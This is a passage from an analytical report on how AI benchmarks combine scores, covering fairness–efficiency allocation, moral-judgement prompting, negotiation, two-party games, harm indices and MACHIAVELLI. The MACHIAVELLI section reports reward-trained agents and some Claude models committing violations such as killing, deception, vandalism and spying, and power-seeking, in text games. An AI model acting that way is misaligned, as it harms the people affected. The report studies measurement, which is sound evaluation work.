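| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 (15) | 69.46 (1) | 28.06 (4) | 31.0 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 (10) | 68.93 (2) | 27.98 (5) | 33.8 (1) |
| Grok-4 | 0.619 (2) | 34.93 (20) | 22.20 (16) | 21.6 (18) |
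| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.438 (18) | 61.27 (5) | 22.20 (17) | 26.8 (11) |
| GPT-5-High | 0.415 (20) | 44.26 (19) | 17.97 (20) | 18.4 (20) |

A different model leads each of the four columns. Kimi-K2 ranks first on fairness and fifteenth on efficiency, while Hunyuan-TurboS ranks first on efficiency and fifteenth on fairness. DeepSeek-V3-0324 leads on neither but has the highest published score. Grok-4 is second on fairness but has the lowest efficiency and finishes sixteenth overall. In about 60% of the 190 possible pairs of models, the fairer model is less efficient.

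Some results hold whichever index we use. GPT-5-High is less fair than every other model and less efficient than all but Grok-4, so 18 models outrank it on any index that rises with both averages. Yet it ranked second on Arena, a leaderboard of general conversational ability, which supports the paper's finding that success on Arena does not predict success as an allocator.

The choice of index matters most among the leaders. The published product gives fairness and efficiency equal exponents, but a designer could raise fairness to a power w before multiplying, with w above 1 giving fairness more weight. Using the published averages, Hunyuan-TurboS ranks first if w is below about 0.08, Claude Sonnet 4 from there to 1.28, DeepSeek-V3-0324 from 1.28 to 1.77, and Kimi-K2 above that, including when fairness is squared.

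### Why Claude Sonnet 4 moves from fifth to first

In the last two columns, the published score is lower than the product of the two averages for 19 of the 20 models. The columns would agree, except for rounding, if Shi and colleagues had multiplied the averages. They probably multiplied fairness by efficiency within each case and then averaged the 63 products, but they do not say how they averaged.

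Suppose a model has fairness of 0.3 and efficiency of 100 in one case, and fairness of 0.7 and efficiency of 40 in another. Multiplying within each case gives 30 and 28, which average 29. Averaging first gives 0.5 and 70, whose product is 35. Averaging first gives a higher result whenever a model tends to be less fair in the cases where it is more efficient. Claude Sonnet 4 has the largest gap between the two results of the 20 models, which suggests that its fairness and efficiency moved in opposite directions from case to case more than the other models' did.

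The figures for random allocation are further evidence that fairness is an average over cases. A case lasts for roughly 100 attempts. Distributing 96 attempts at random among 12 recipients produces a Gini coefficient of about 0.18, so fairness is about 0.82, close to the published 0.817. If fairness had been calculated from each recipient's total tasks over all 63 cases, the chance differences would nearly have cancelled and it would have been about 0.98.

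This is the earlier question about the order of averaging, with cases in place of episodes. Multiplying within each case makes sense if every case is a separate town, because a fair distribution in one doesn't help people in another. If the same 12 people lived through all 63 cases, adding up each person's tasks before calculating the Gini coefficient would make more sense. Multiplying the two published averages does neither, so Claude Sonnet 4's first place is a sign that the ranking is fragile, not a corrected result.

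The paper's figures are also inconsistent. In the appendix, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 30.22 under the standard instructions instead of 27.98. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scores 30.04 there, so Claude Sonnet 4 is first even on the published formula. The paper does not explain the 2.24-point difference between Claude Sonnet 4's two scores, which is larger than the 2.15 points between first and fifth place in the main table.

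DeepSeek-V3.1's fairness is 0.531 in the main table and 0.469 in part of the appendix. These add up to 1, so one of them is probably the Gini coefficient rather than the fairness score. Another appendix table lists what are evidently Gini coefficients for nine models, including 0.531 for DeepSeek-V3.1, so its fairness is more likely 0.469. With that correction, the model would fall from third to eighth on the product of averages, and Claude Sonnet 4 would still be first.

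### Simple strategies that beat the models

Shi and colleagues compared the models with four fixed strategies. One assigns each attempt at random. The fairness strategy chooses whoever has had the fewest tasks and breaks ties by return on investment. The efficiency strategy chooses from a small group with the highest returns so far, and the hybrid strategy chooses from the top six. The last column of the table is a rescaled Gini coefficient, explained below.

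| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Published score | Score with rescaled Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness strategy | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 | 36.2 |
| Efficiency strategy | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 | 28.0 |
| Random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 | 27.1 |
| Hybrid strategy | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 | 15.4 |

Random allocation would rank sixth among the models, ahead of 15 of them. The fairness strategy, which needs little more than a count of tasks, scores 21% more than the best model. These results make it hard to treat the leaderboard as a measure of sophisticated judgement.

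The efficiency strategy is a more serious problem for the index. Shi and colleagues chose a product so that an allocator could not score well by pursuing one goal at the complete expense of the other. They expect a highly efficient but deeply unequal strategy to be "heavily penalized". Yet the efficiency strategy, with a fairness of only 0.25, scores higher than all 20 models.

Suppose k of the 12 recipients share the tasks equally and the rest get none. The Gini coefficient is then 1 − k/12, so fairness is k/12. If three recipients did all the work and nine did none, fairness would be 0.25. Under the scoring formula, an allocator can drop half of the recipients it serves and keep the same score if its return doubles.

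The product penalizes unfairness. The efficiency strategy's return is 76% higher than the most efficient model's, but its score is only 4% higher than the best model's. The penalty is proportional, though, so a large enough return can always outweigh it. Fairness also can never reach zero, because even an allocator that gives everything to one recipient has a fairness of 1/12.

An older index removes that remainder. In *The AI Economist* (2020), AI agents in a simulated economy gather materials, build houses and pay taxes, while another AI system sets the tax rates to try to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. Equality is 1 − Gini × N/(N − 1) for N agents, which is exactly 0 if one agent owns everything.

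We can apply this rescaling to the benchmark without the results for each case. With 12 recipients, the new fairness is (12 × old fairness − 1)/11. If the published score is an average of products, the new score is (12 × published score − efficiency)/11. The efficiency strategy falls from 31.24 to about 23.0, and eight models beat it. Random allocation would rank second, just behind DeepSeek-V3-0324. Both versions of the formula are reasonable ways to turn a Gini coefficient into a fairness score, but the efficiency strategy, which neglects most recipients, beats every model tested only under the original version.

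It is also doubtful that the product favours a balanced strategy in this benchmark. An allocator that made half its attempts by the fairness strategy and half by the efficiency strategy would have a fairness of about 0.60. If attempts succeeded equally often under both strategies, its efficiency would be about 59, because the more expensive half accounts for most of the cost. Its product would then be about 36, below the 37 for the fairness strategy alone and above the 31 for the efficiency strategy alone. If the efficiency strategy's attempts succeeded twice as often, the blend would score about 43 and beat both. Whether a balanced strategy scores best therefore depends on the recipients as well as the formula.

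The hybrid strategy's last place is weaker evidence against the paper's rationale than it appears, because its low score reflects a poor return. The paper describes the strategy as a balance between efficiency and broad participation. It always chooses from the half of the recipients with the best returns so far, yet its efficiency is only 1% higher than that of random allocation, so it may have identified the wrong recipients. A strategy that balanced the two goals more competently could do much better.

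### Whether the models favour efficiency

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a utilitarian orientation, meaning that the models put group productivity ahead of equality. The comparison with random allocation gives this some support, since all 20 models were less fair and more efficient than random allocation.

Some allocators gained very little efficiency for the fairness they gave up. GPT-5-High was about half as fair as random allocation and only 31% more efficient. A mayor who cared only about productivity and was good at the job would have come much closer to the efficiency strategy's 122. Low fairness may therefore reflect poor judgement about who is productive as well as a preference for productivity.

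Poor judgement is a plausible explanation in some cases. Grok-4's task assignments correlated at 0.88 with the recipients' opening profiles and only 0.26 with their returns. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76. Grok-4 seems to have kept relying on recipients' credentials long after their results were available.

Shi and colleagues also limited nine models to a one-sentence explanation for each choice and report that this made them more utilitarian. Inequality rose in eight of the nine, but efficiency rose in only five. Hunyuan-TurboS's fairness fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and its efficiency fell from 69 to 47, so someone who cared only about total output would have no reason to welcome the change.

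*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that could help separate preference from ability. One of its tests also has language models allocate tasks, with a trade-off between efficiency and equality. The paper reports where each model falls between the two goals and does not treat either end as correct. It adds a reliability score for how consistent the model's choices are and a competency score for how well the model does when given a single clear goal. A model with low fairness probably does favour efficiency if its competency is high, but if its competency is low, its allocations are weak evidence of what it favours.

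The standard prompt instructs the mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" but does not mention that the score is a product. A model could follow this instruction sensibly but get a low score because it balances fairness and efficiency differently than the product does.

Adding one sentence to the prompt could also change the balance between fairness and efficiency considerably. When Shi and colleagues told ten of the models that they risked dismissal for being unfair, average fairness rose by 0.08 and average efficiency fell by 6.3. The table shows the results for two of these models.

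| Model and prompt | Fairness | Efficiency | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, standard | 0.480 | 71.81 | 30.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, threatened | 0.704 | 53.16 | 33.56 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS, standard | 0.449 | 69.45 | 28.06 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS, threatened | 0.578 | 50.44 | 26.28 |

Both models became fairer and less efficient. The product of fairness and efficiency rose for Claude Sonnet 4 and fell for Hunyuan-TurboS, because Claude Sonnet 4 gained proportionally more fairness for a similar proportional loss of efficiency. A developer would reject the threat for both models if ranking by efficiency alone, and adopt it for both if ranking by fairness alone.

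### What the score treats as welfare

In the prompt, recipients earn a commission whether or not they succeed, which is a reason to treat task counts as welfare. If every task pays the same and takes the same effort, the number of tasks is a fair measure of income. It is a poor measure of welfare if some tasks are much harder than others, or if work is a burden. In Clean Up, for example, equal hours of cleaning would mean equal sacrifice rather than equal benefit.

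The score can also fall when someone gains and nobody loses. Suppose all 12 recipients have eight tasks, and then one gets eight more while the overall return on investment stays the same. Fairness falls from 1 to about 0.93, and the score falls by 7%. The Gini coefficient has the same property, and the benchmark's other factor doesn't offset it because that factor measures output per unit of cost, not the extra income.

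The index in *The AI Economist* (2020) avoids this because it calculates both equality and productivity from the agents' holdings of money, so extra money for one agent never lowers the score. One of the benchmark's two factors measures the distribution of work and the other measures the return on computing costs, so their product is not a welfare function of the recipients' outcomes in the same sense as a sum or a minimum.

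Units do not affect a ranking by product, as with Nash welfare, so it does not matter that a sample of the mayor's feedback records a success as 100 points while the paper's formula gives it 1. If fairness and efficiency were simply added, efficiency would almost entirely determine the ranking, because the models' efficiency scores range from 35 to 69 and their fairness scores only from 0.42 to 0.64.

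In a product, each factor's proportional spread determines how far it can separate the scores. The most efficient model is almost twice as efficient as the least efficient, whereas the fairest is only about 1.5 times as fair as the least fair. Efficiency can therefore separate these models more than fairness can, although the formula appears to treat the two alike.

A designer might try to give the two columns equal influence by rescaling each so that the lowest model gets 0 and the highest gets 1, then averaging them. Kimi-K2 would then rank first with 0.684, followed by DeepSeek-V3-0324 with 0.678 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 0.661. But if we remove Grok-4, whose low efficiency sets the bottom of the efficiency scale, Claude Sonnet 4 moves up to first with 0.658 and Kimi-K2 drops to fourth with 0.566. Hall and colleagues' objection to normalised costs applies here, because the order of the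 leading models depends on whether a model near the bottom of the leaderboard is included.

Reversals between fixed policies also occur in economic simulations. *The AI Economist* (2021) compares two tax systems, one based on US federal rates and one on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The Saez system always did better on a sum of utilities that gave more weight to people with lower incomes, but the federal system often did better on equality multiplied by productivity. Unlike the allocators in the benchmark, the AI system that set taxes could be retrained for either objective, and it achieved the highest welfare on both.

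## Ethics and negotiation benchmarks whose rankings barely changed

Changing the index reordered the top of the allocation benchmark's ranking, but it barely changed the rankings in three other benchmarks from 2026, which test moral judgement, negotiation and two-party conflicts.

### Prompts that are better at everything

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared ten prompting strategies, which are templates for putting a question to a language model. Few-Shot shows the model five solved examples first, and Few-Shot-CoT adds a line or two of reasoning to each. Thought Experiment leads the model through a series of questions about the case before it answers.

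Each strategy gets two scores, averaged over four models. The competence score covers three tests of moral judgement, including one that checks whether a model's verdict changes when a small edit to the story should change it. The safety score rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. On each measure, the worst of the 40 combinations of model and strategy gets 0 and the best gets 1.

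Thomas and colleagues combined the two scores using the harmonic mean, then tried the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean, and a harmonic mean that gave less weight to the easiest test. The top three strategies stayed the same, and no strategy moved more than one place. The minimum in the table was calculated for this report from the published scores, with ranks in brackets.

| Strategy | Competence | Safety | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean | Minimum |
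|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-Shot-CoT | 0.967 | 0.686 | 0.803 (1) | 0.826 (1) | 0.686 (2) |
| Few-Shot | 0.948 | 0.695 | 0.802 (2) | 0.821 (2) | 0.695 (1) |
| Role Prompting | 0.934 | 0.636 | 0.757 (3) | 0.785 (3) | 0.636 (3) |
| Plan-and-Solve | 0.894 | 0.512 | 0.651 (4) | 0.703 (4) | 0.512 (4) |
| Zero-Shot-CoT | 0.827 | 0.508 | 0.629 (5) | 0.668 (5) | 0.508 (5) |
| Zero-Shot | 0.847 | 0.358 | 0.504 (6) | 0.603 (6) | 0.358 (7) |
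| Value-Grounded | 0.686 | 0.396 | 0.502 (7) | 0.541 (8) | 0.396 (6) |
| First-Principles | 0.845 | 0.348 | 0.493 (8) | 0.596 (7) | 0.348 (8) |
| Thought Experiment | 0.136 | 0.647 | 0.224 (9) | 0.392 (9) | 0.136 (10) |
| Self-Correct | 0.143 | 0.500 | 0.223 (10) | 0.322 (10) | 0.143 (9) |

Few-Shot-CoT and Few-Shot both beat each of the other eight strategies on both scores, so they take the top two places under any index that rises with both scores. In 30 of the 45 possible pairs of strategies, one is better than the other on both scores.

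Economists have studied this condition in rankings of countries. In *Rank robustness of composite indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) showed that some comparisons in the Human Development Index survive any change in the weights, while others are fragile. In *Composite Indices* (2013), they connected the share of robust comparisons to Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. For competence and safety, tau is (30 − 15)/45, or about 0.33, so the two scores are only weakly correlated.

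The rankings are stable partly because, in 11 of the 15 disputed pairs, the strategy with the higher minimum also has the higher total. With two scores, that strategy passes the dominance test for indices that do not favour imbalance. The other four pairs are all neighbours in the harmonic ranking: Few-Shot-CoT and Few-Shot, Zero-Shot and Value-Grounded, Value-Grounded and First-Principles, and Thought Experiment and Self-Correct. No power mean from the minimum to the arithmetic mean could therefore move any strategy more than one place from its harmonic rank.

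The same study's ranking of the four models is less stable. GPT-4.1 leads on both competence and safety, so it ranks first by the arithmetic mean, harmonic mean and minimum. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 0.722 for competence and 0.596 for safety, DeepSeek V3.1 scores 0.688 and 0.626, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.621 and 0.639. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore ranks second by the arithmetic mean, third by the harmonic mean and last by the minimum. Thomas and colleagues found a similar fall when they weighted safety more than competence. They found no statistically significant difference between the three lower-ranked models on the harmonic mean, so the data provide little basis for preferring any of the three orders.

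### Negotiators that do well for both sides

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks in which language models bargain as buyers and sellers over price and other terms, such as delivery time or lease length. A higher price only moves money from buyer to seller, but the other terms can create value. If fast delivery is worth $10 to the buyer and costs the seller $4, including it adds $6 to their joint gain.

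Each side's outcome, r, is its gain as a share of the largest joint gain available. With the paper's settings, a valid deal in round t scores

0.99^(t − 1) × (20 + 320 × r_buyer × r_seller)

This is Nash welfare with a bonus for reaching a deal and a small penalty for delay. The choice of index can change how individual deals rank. A first-round deal that captures all the value but splits it 0.9 to 0.1 scores 48.8. One that gives each side 0.35 scores 59.2, although it wastes 30% of the value. Adding the two sides' shares would rank the second deal lower.

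Liu and colleagues re-scored all the results using the plain Nash product, the sum and the minimum. The last column, a new calculation, gives the average gap between the two sides' outcomes, which equals the sum minus twice the minimum.

| Model | Published score | Nash product | Sum | Minimum | Gap between sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.3 | 0.075 | 0.54 | 0.148 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6 | 0.060 | 0.41 | 0.119 | 0.17 |
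| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.8 | 0.064 | 0.43 | 0.126 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.1 | 0.043 | 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.18 |
| InternVL3-38B | 22.9 | 0.044 | 0.29 | 0.085 | 0.12 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads on all three welfare formulas. It also had the highest average score for both buyers and sellers, so it did not sacrifice one side for the other, which a different formula might have penalised more heavily. Every formula gives zero to failed deals and to deals that leave one side worse off than no deal, which also makes the rankings more similar.

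Claude Sonnet 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 on all three formulas but trails it on the published score. The gap is small: over three random seeds, GPT-5.4 averaged 35.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 34.9, with standard deviations of about 1. GPT-5.4 ran out of time in 3.1% of tasks, compared with 7.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and usually finished sooner.

Liu and colleagues also describe the two weakest models, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B, as nearly tied. They are nearly tied on the Nash product and the minimum, but Qwen3-VL-32B's sum is about a fifth higher. It created more value than InternVL3-38B but divided it less evenly.

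All three formulas reward larger gains. Ranking the models only by the gap between buyer and seller, with the smallest gap first, would put InternVL3-38B first and Gemini 3.1 Pro last. Gemini's deals created the most value but also left the two sides furthest apart. The ranking is therefore stable across welfare formulas but not under measures of inequality.

How a benchmark measures each person's outcome can matter more than the formula that combines the outcomes. Liu and colleagues re-scored the same contracts, assuming diminishing returns from delivery speed and all other non-price terms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then led on the Nash product with 0.071, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 0.068.

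### Why Chicken is the exception

Cobben and colleagues' high-stakes scenarios use six kinds of two-party game, and the utilitarian, Nash and minimum formulas disagree about the best outcome only in Chicken. The table shows typical payoffs for that game. Each value in the Nash column is the product of the two sides' gains over −8, the lowest payoff.

| What the two sides do | Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Nash welfare |
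|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give way | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 11 × 11 = 121 |
| One gives way | 6, 0 | 6 | 0 | 14 × 8 = 112 |
| Neither gives way | −8, −8 | −16 | −8 | 0 |

The first two outcomes again have equal sums. If the side that holds firm got 7 instead of 6, the sum would be higher when only one side gives way, by 7 to 6, but Nash welfare would still be higher when both do, by 121 to 120. At 8, Nash welfare would also be higher when only one side gives way. The minimum would always be higher when both give way, since a side that gives way alone still gets 0.

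In Chicken, the sum of payoffs is higher when both sides give way only if twice the payoff each then receives exceeds the combined payoffs when only one side gives way. Cobben and colleagues found that this holds in 61% of their 379 Chicken scenarios. The two totals are equal in another 33%, and the total is higher when only one side gives way in the remaining 6%. These last two groups, about 148 scenarios, make up the 10% of the benchmark where the formulas disagree.

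The same test applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. All 490 scenarios pass, most by a wide margin. The formulas agree there because of the payoffs GPT-5.1 chose when it wrote the scenarios, not because of the game's structure. If mutual cooperation gave each side 3, and exploiting a cooperator gave the exploiter 9 and the cooperator −1, the sum would favour exploitation by 8 to 6.

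In the other four games, some matching choice is better for both sides than any mismatch, so any formula that rises with both payoffs ranks every mismatch below that choice. Because each game has only four possible outcomes, this leaves very little room for the formulas to produce different rankings.

Only the best outcome earns a point, so the formulas can give identical scores even when they rank the other outcomes differently. In the example above, the minimum is 0 if one side gives way and −8 if neither does, but neither outcome earns a point.

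Cobben and colleagues had each model play both sides. Here are some of the results for Chicken, given as the percentage of scenarios in which each model reached the best outcome.

| Model | Utilitarian | Minimum | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 92 | 97 | 93 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87 | 93 | 88 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66 | 59 | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54 | 40 | 42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 27 | 26 |
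| Average of all 15 models | 77 | 77 | 74 |

Switching from the sum to the minimum left the average score the same and the models' order in Chicken almost unchanged, but it widened the gap between models. Models that usually gave way gained up to six points, and more aggressive ones lost up to 14. When Grok 4.1 Fast held firm on one side only, the sum often counted the result as a tie for best, while the minimum counted it as a failure.

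Chicken makes up a quarter of the benchmark, so these changes have a smaller effect on the overall ranking. Weighting each game's published results by its number of scenarios gives nearly the same order under the sum and the minimum. Only the models in eleventh to thirteenth place change order. On the sum, Qwen3 8B (about 48%) leads Gemini 3 Pro (about 47%) and DeepSeek V3.2 (about 46%). On the minimum, the order is reversed, but the three are only about one point apart.

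Cobben and colleagues report averages across all six games of 61% for the sum and 68% for the minimum. These are not comparable, because the average for the sum weights games by their number of scenarios and the average for the minimum weights all games equally. With equal weights, the average for the sum is also 68%.

### Close relatives and the minimum

A robustness check is weak evidence if it compares only similar formulas. *ATLAS* concludes that its choice of mean has little effect on rankings, but it bases this on the harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means, which are close together among the power means. The minimum is much further from them. A model with category scores of 90, 90 and 30 gets 70 by the arithmetic mean and 54 by the harmonic mean, but only 30 by the minimum.

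*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from outside ethics in which using the minimum changed the rankings substantially. For two measures of the complexity of models' internal representations, the paper uses the maximum by default. Rankings by the mean or median had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 to 0.98 with the default ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order. With the minimum, the correlation fell to 0.64 for one measure and −0.31 for the other, which a check of only the mean and median would have missed.

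Cobben et al. and Liu et al. both included the minimum, so their results are stronger evidence of stable rankings than a comparison of neighbouring means would be. Thomas et al. left it out, but their published scores show that including it would have barely changed the ranking of strategies.

Individual models can also move many places even when two rankings are highly correlated. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark of 42 small models that process images and text, reports a Spearman correlation of at least 0.94 between its ranking by harmonic mean and its rankings by arithmetic mean, geometric mean or minimum. Yet switching from the harmonic to the arithmetic mean moved some models by up to ten places. With 42 models, we would see a correlation of 0.94 if every model moved by about four places. A buyer choosing between two models should compare their scores under each formula.

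### Same order, different scores

Scores can change even when the ranking does not. Thought Experiment stays ninth when Thomas and colleagues replace the harmonic mean with the arithmetic mean, but its score rises from 0.224 to 0.392. The leading strategy's score is 3.6 times Thought Experiment's under the harmonic mean and 2.1 times under the arithmetic mean.

The choice of index affects how many strategies pass a fixed threshold. If a developer accepted every strategy that scored at least 0.55, three would pass by the minimum, five by the harmonic mean, six by the geometric mean and seven by the arithmetic mean. Thomas and colleagues warn against using their score as an absolute safety threshold, partly because the score depends on which models and strategies are in the pool.

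The payoffs in a game can have a similar effect. Cobben and colleagues replaced the payoffs in each scenario 1,000 times with random numbers that kept the same order from highest to lowest, then re-scored the models' original choices by the sum of the payoffs. No model moved more than two places in the ranking, but scores fell by an average of eight points, entirely because of the game of Chicken.

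The choice of index also affects how serious a problem appears. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro negotiated worse in markets with several buyers or sellers than in one-to-one deals. Its score fell by about 10% on the sum and 19% on the minimum. Someone deciding whether this weakness is worth fixing might reach a different conclusion depending on which index they used.

The size of a gap matters even more when a developer uses the score to improve a system. Thought Experiment ranks ninth under both the arithmetic and harmonic means, but raising its safety score by 0.1 would add 0.05 to its arithmetic mean and only about 0.005 to its harmonic mean. Raising its competence score by 0.1 would add 0.05 to the arithmetic mean and about 0.12 to the harmonic mean. A developer using the harmonic mean would therefore work on competence first, while one using the arithmetic mean would have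 no reason to prefer either.

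## How harm benchmarks count, weigh and average bad outcomes

When a benchmark records harm, its designers have to decide how small harms to many people compare with a large harm to one. Suppose agent X does harm of size 1 to each of six people, while agent Y does harm of size 5 to one of the six and none to the others. Lower scores are better on every index in the table.

| Index | X: (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | Y: (5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | Better agent |
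|---|---|---|---|
| Number harmed | 6 | 1 | Y |
| Total harm | 6 | 5 | Y |
| Average harm per victim | 1 | 5 | X |
| Sum of squares | 6 | 25 | X |
| Largest harm | 1 | 5 | X |

Total harm is the number of people harmed multiplied by the average harm per victim, so a benchmark that reports only one of these factors doesn't measure the total. Reporting only the average is especially risky because an agent can lower it by harming another person less severely. For example, if an agent that did harm of size 5 to one person also did harm of size 1 to a second, its average would fall from 5 to 3.

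### Exponents for harm and poverty

The power mean can also aggregate harms, using each person's harm h in place of their outcome and an exponent p of at least 1. Cousins calls such an index malfare, the counterpart of welfare, and a developer tries to minimise it. At p = 1 it is the average harm, and as p grows it approaches the largest harm. X scores 1 at every p, while Y scores about 0.83 at p = 1 and 2.04 at p = 2. X becomes the better option once p exceeds about 1.11, so even a mild objection to concentrated harm favours X.

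If a benchmark adds up h^p, where h is the harm to each person and p is below 1, an agent could improve its score by shifting harm from a lightly harmed person to a badly harmed one. The extreme case is the number of people harmed, which is the limit of this sum as p approaches 0. It counts each harmed person once, however severe the harm, just as species richness counts each species once, however abundant it is.

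A designer could instead subtract each person's harm from a starting level of wellbeing and use Nash welfare, but the ranking then depends on the starting level chosen. Here, Nash welfare ranks X higher if everyone starts at 10 and Y higher if everyone starts at 20. Malfare avoids this problem by measuring from zero harm, though the designer still has to measure different harms, such as a theft and an injury, on a common scale.

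Economists face the same choice between incidence and severity when they measure poverty. The Foster–Greer–Thorbecke measures, which three economists proposed in 1984, start from a poverty line z. For a population of N people, the measure with exponent α is

P(α) = (1/N) × Σ ((z − yᵢ)/z)^α

where the sum covers only people whose income yᵢ is below the line. At α = 0, this is the share of people who are poor. At α = 1, it is the average shortfall as a share of the line, with everyone above the line counted as zero. At α = 2, large shortfalls have extra weight.

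Suppose the line is $10 a day. In village X, all six people have $9. In village Y, one person has $5 and the other five have at least $10.

| Exponent α | Village X | Village Y | Less poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about 0.17 | Y |
| 1 | 0.10 | about 0.08 | Y |
| 2 | 0.01 | about 0.04 | X |

The shortfalls are the agents' harms divided by 10, so the order again flips at about 1.11.

The exponent also affects whom an official would help. With $5 a day to give away, the official could lift five people from $9 to $10 or one person from $5 to $10. Helping the five reduces the headcount more, helping the one reduces the squared shortfall more, and either choice reduces the average shortfall by the same amount. A developer who has to reduce a count of harmful responses has a similar reason to work on the borderline cases and leave the worst ones alone.

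### What MACHIAVELLI counts

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the MACHIAVELLI games and used language models to label more than half a million scenes. It uses the labels to score agents on ethical violations (such as killing or stealing), disutility (harm to the characters' wellbeing) and power-seeking. A violation score is the number of scenes in which the agent breaks a rule, as a percentage of the number for an agent that acts at random.

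Every model is compared with the same random agent, so adding a model cannot change another model's score, unlike in ProMoral-Bench. But the score shows only relative frequency. A score of 150 could mean that the model kills in 3 scenes and the random agent in 2, or that the model kills in 30 and the random agent in 20.

Scaling also raises the question of how to average over games. In this invented example, each entry is the number of scenes in one game in which an agent kills someone.

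| Agent | Game 1 | Game 2 | Average of the two scaled scores | Scaled score for both games together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 4 | 10 | 125 | 64 |
| D | 1 | 24 | 85 | 114 |

D ranks first if the designer scales within each game and then averages. Adding the counts before scaling puts C first, with 14 killing scenes to D's 25. The first method gives the games equal weight, so two extra killing scenes in the peaceful game count against C as much as twenty would in the violent one.

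A count of scenes leaves out differences in severity. A scene in which the agent kills one character adds as much to the count as one in which it kills a hundred. A lie about a birthday present and a lie that starts a war both count once as deception. The count also isn't adjusted for the length of a game, so an agent that lies in 10 of 20 scenes has the same count as one that lies in 10 of 200.

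Separate scores for killing, stealing and spying restore some of this information, because readers can apply their own view of which is worse. A pooled count of all violations removes it, since an agent could replace ten thefts with ten killings and keep the same total. The disutility score may reflect some of the difference, because it depends on how the characters fare and not on which rule the agent broke. An agent that tells a lie to save someone's life could score badly on violations but well on disutility.

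### Thirty games out of 134

MACHIAVELLI averages its best-known results over only 30 of its 134 games. It selected games in which agents trained for reward behaved badly, so that points and harm went together. On those games, a reward-trained agent behaved worse than a random one. A critic who tried to reproduce the work called this finding misleading because it leaves out the 104 games that did not fit the pattern.

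The objection is correct if readers take the result as an estimate of how often pursuing reward leads to harm. Leaving a game out gives it a weight of zero, and here the weights depended on the result. But the selection makes sense for testing whether a new training method reduces harm, because games with no temptation to cause harm would reveal little about this.

The same critic pointed out that the comparison between kinds of agent was uneven. The reward-trained agents practised each game at least several hundred times, while the language models had no practice and saw only the current scene, with no record of earlier ones. The gap between their scores therefore reflects experience and memory as well as any difference in how willing they were to do harm.

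In 2026, an engineer rebuilt the benchmark for Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI systems, and ran the Claude models then available on the 30 games. The models were not significantly better than random on a surprising number of measures. A version of Opus did worse than random on vandalism, as did a version of Sonnet on spying.

These results are worth investigating further, but there is too little data to rank the models. Each model played each game once, and Opus completed only 24 games because the engineer ran out of credits. The models also predate Claude Fable 5, so the scores do not describe the current generation.

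With so few runs, scaling scores by a random agent's results can magnify the effect of chance events. If a random agent commits vandalism in an average of 0.2 scenes in some game, a model that does so in one scene scores 500 for that game. That one scene adds about 17 points to an average over 30 games.

The original program also picks an action at random when a language model fails to give a usable answer, which affects comparisons with older results. Suppose a model would commit half as many violations as a random agent but gives unusable answers half the time. Its score would be somewhere near 75 instead of 50. Random substitution would improve the score of a model that would otherwise behave worse than random. The engineer used a different answer format for the Claude models, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the 2023 ones.

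### Deciding which responses count as harmful

Many safety benchmarks use a judge, a language model that labels or rates each response, to decide which responses are harmful. The cut-off between safe and unsafe determines which responses are counted as harmful, much as a poverty line determines who is counted as poor.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) audits five benchmarks and puts their results on a common scale of safe or unsafe. One of them, HEx-PHI, rates harm from 1 to 5, and the audit counts a 4 or 5 as unsafe. Suppose one model gets a 3 on all ten of its responses, while another gets two 5s and eight 1s. The first has an unsafe rate of 0% and an average rating of 3. The second has an unsafe rate of 20% and an average rating of 1.8, so the two indices rank the models in opposite orders.

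This matters more when many responses are near the cut-off. The actual HEx-PHI ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, so the conversion probably lost less information than in the example, though it still treated a 4 and a 5 as equally bad. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) adds that a pass/fail label can merge different causes of failure, such as a lack of ability and a conflict between instructions.

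Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested how much a safety score depends on the test questions and how much on the scoring set-up (the judge, its instructions and its scale). They gave 13 open models the questions from all five benchmarks and scored every set of answers with all five set-ups. Each model answered each question once, so differences in scores between set-ups could not come from different answers.

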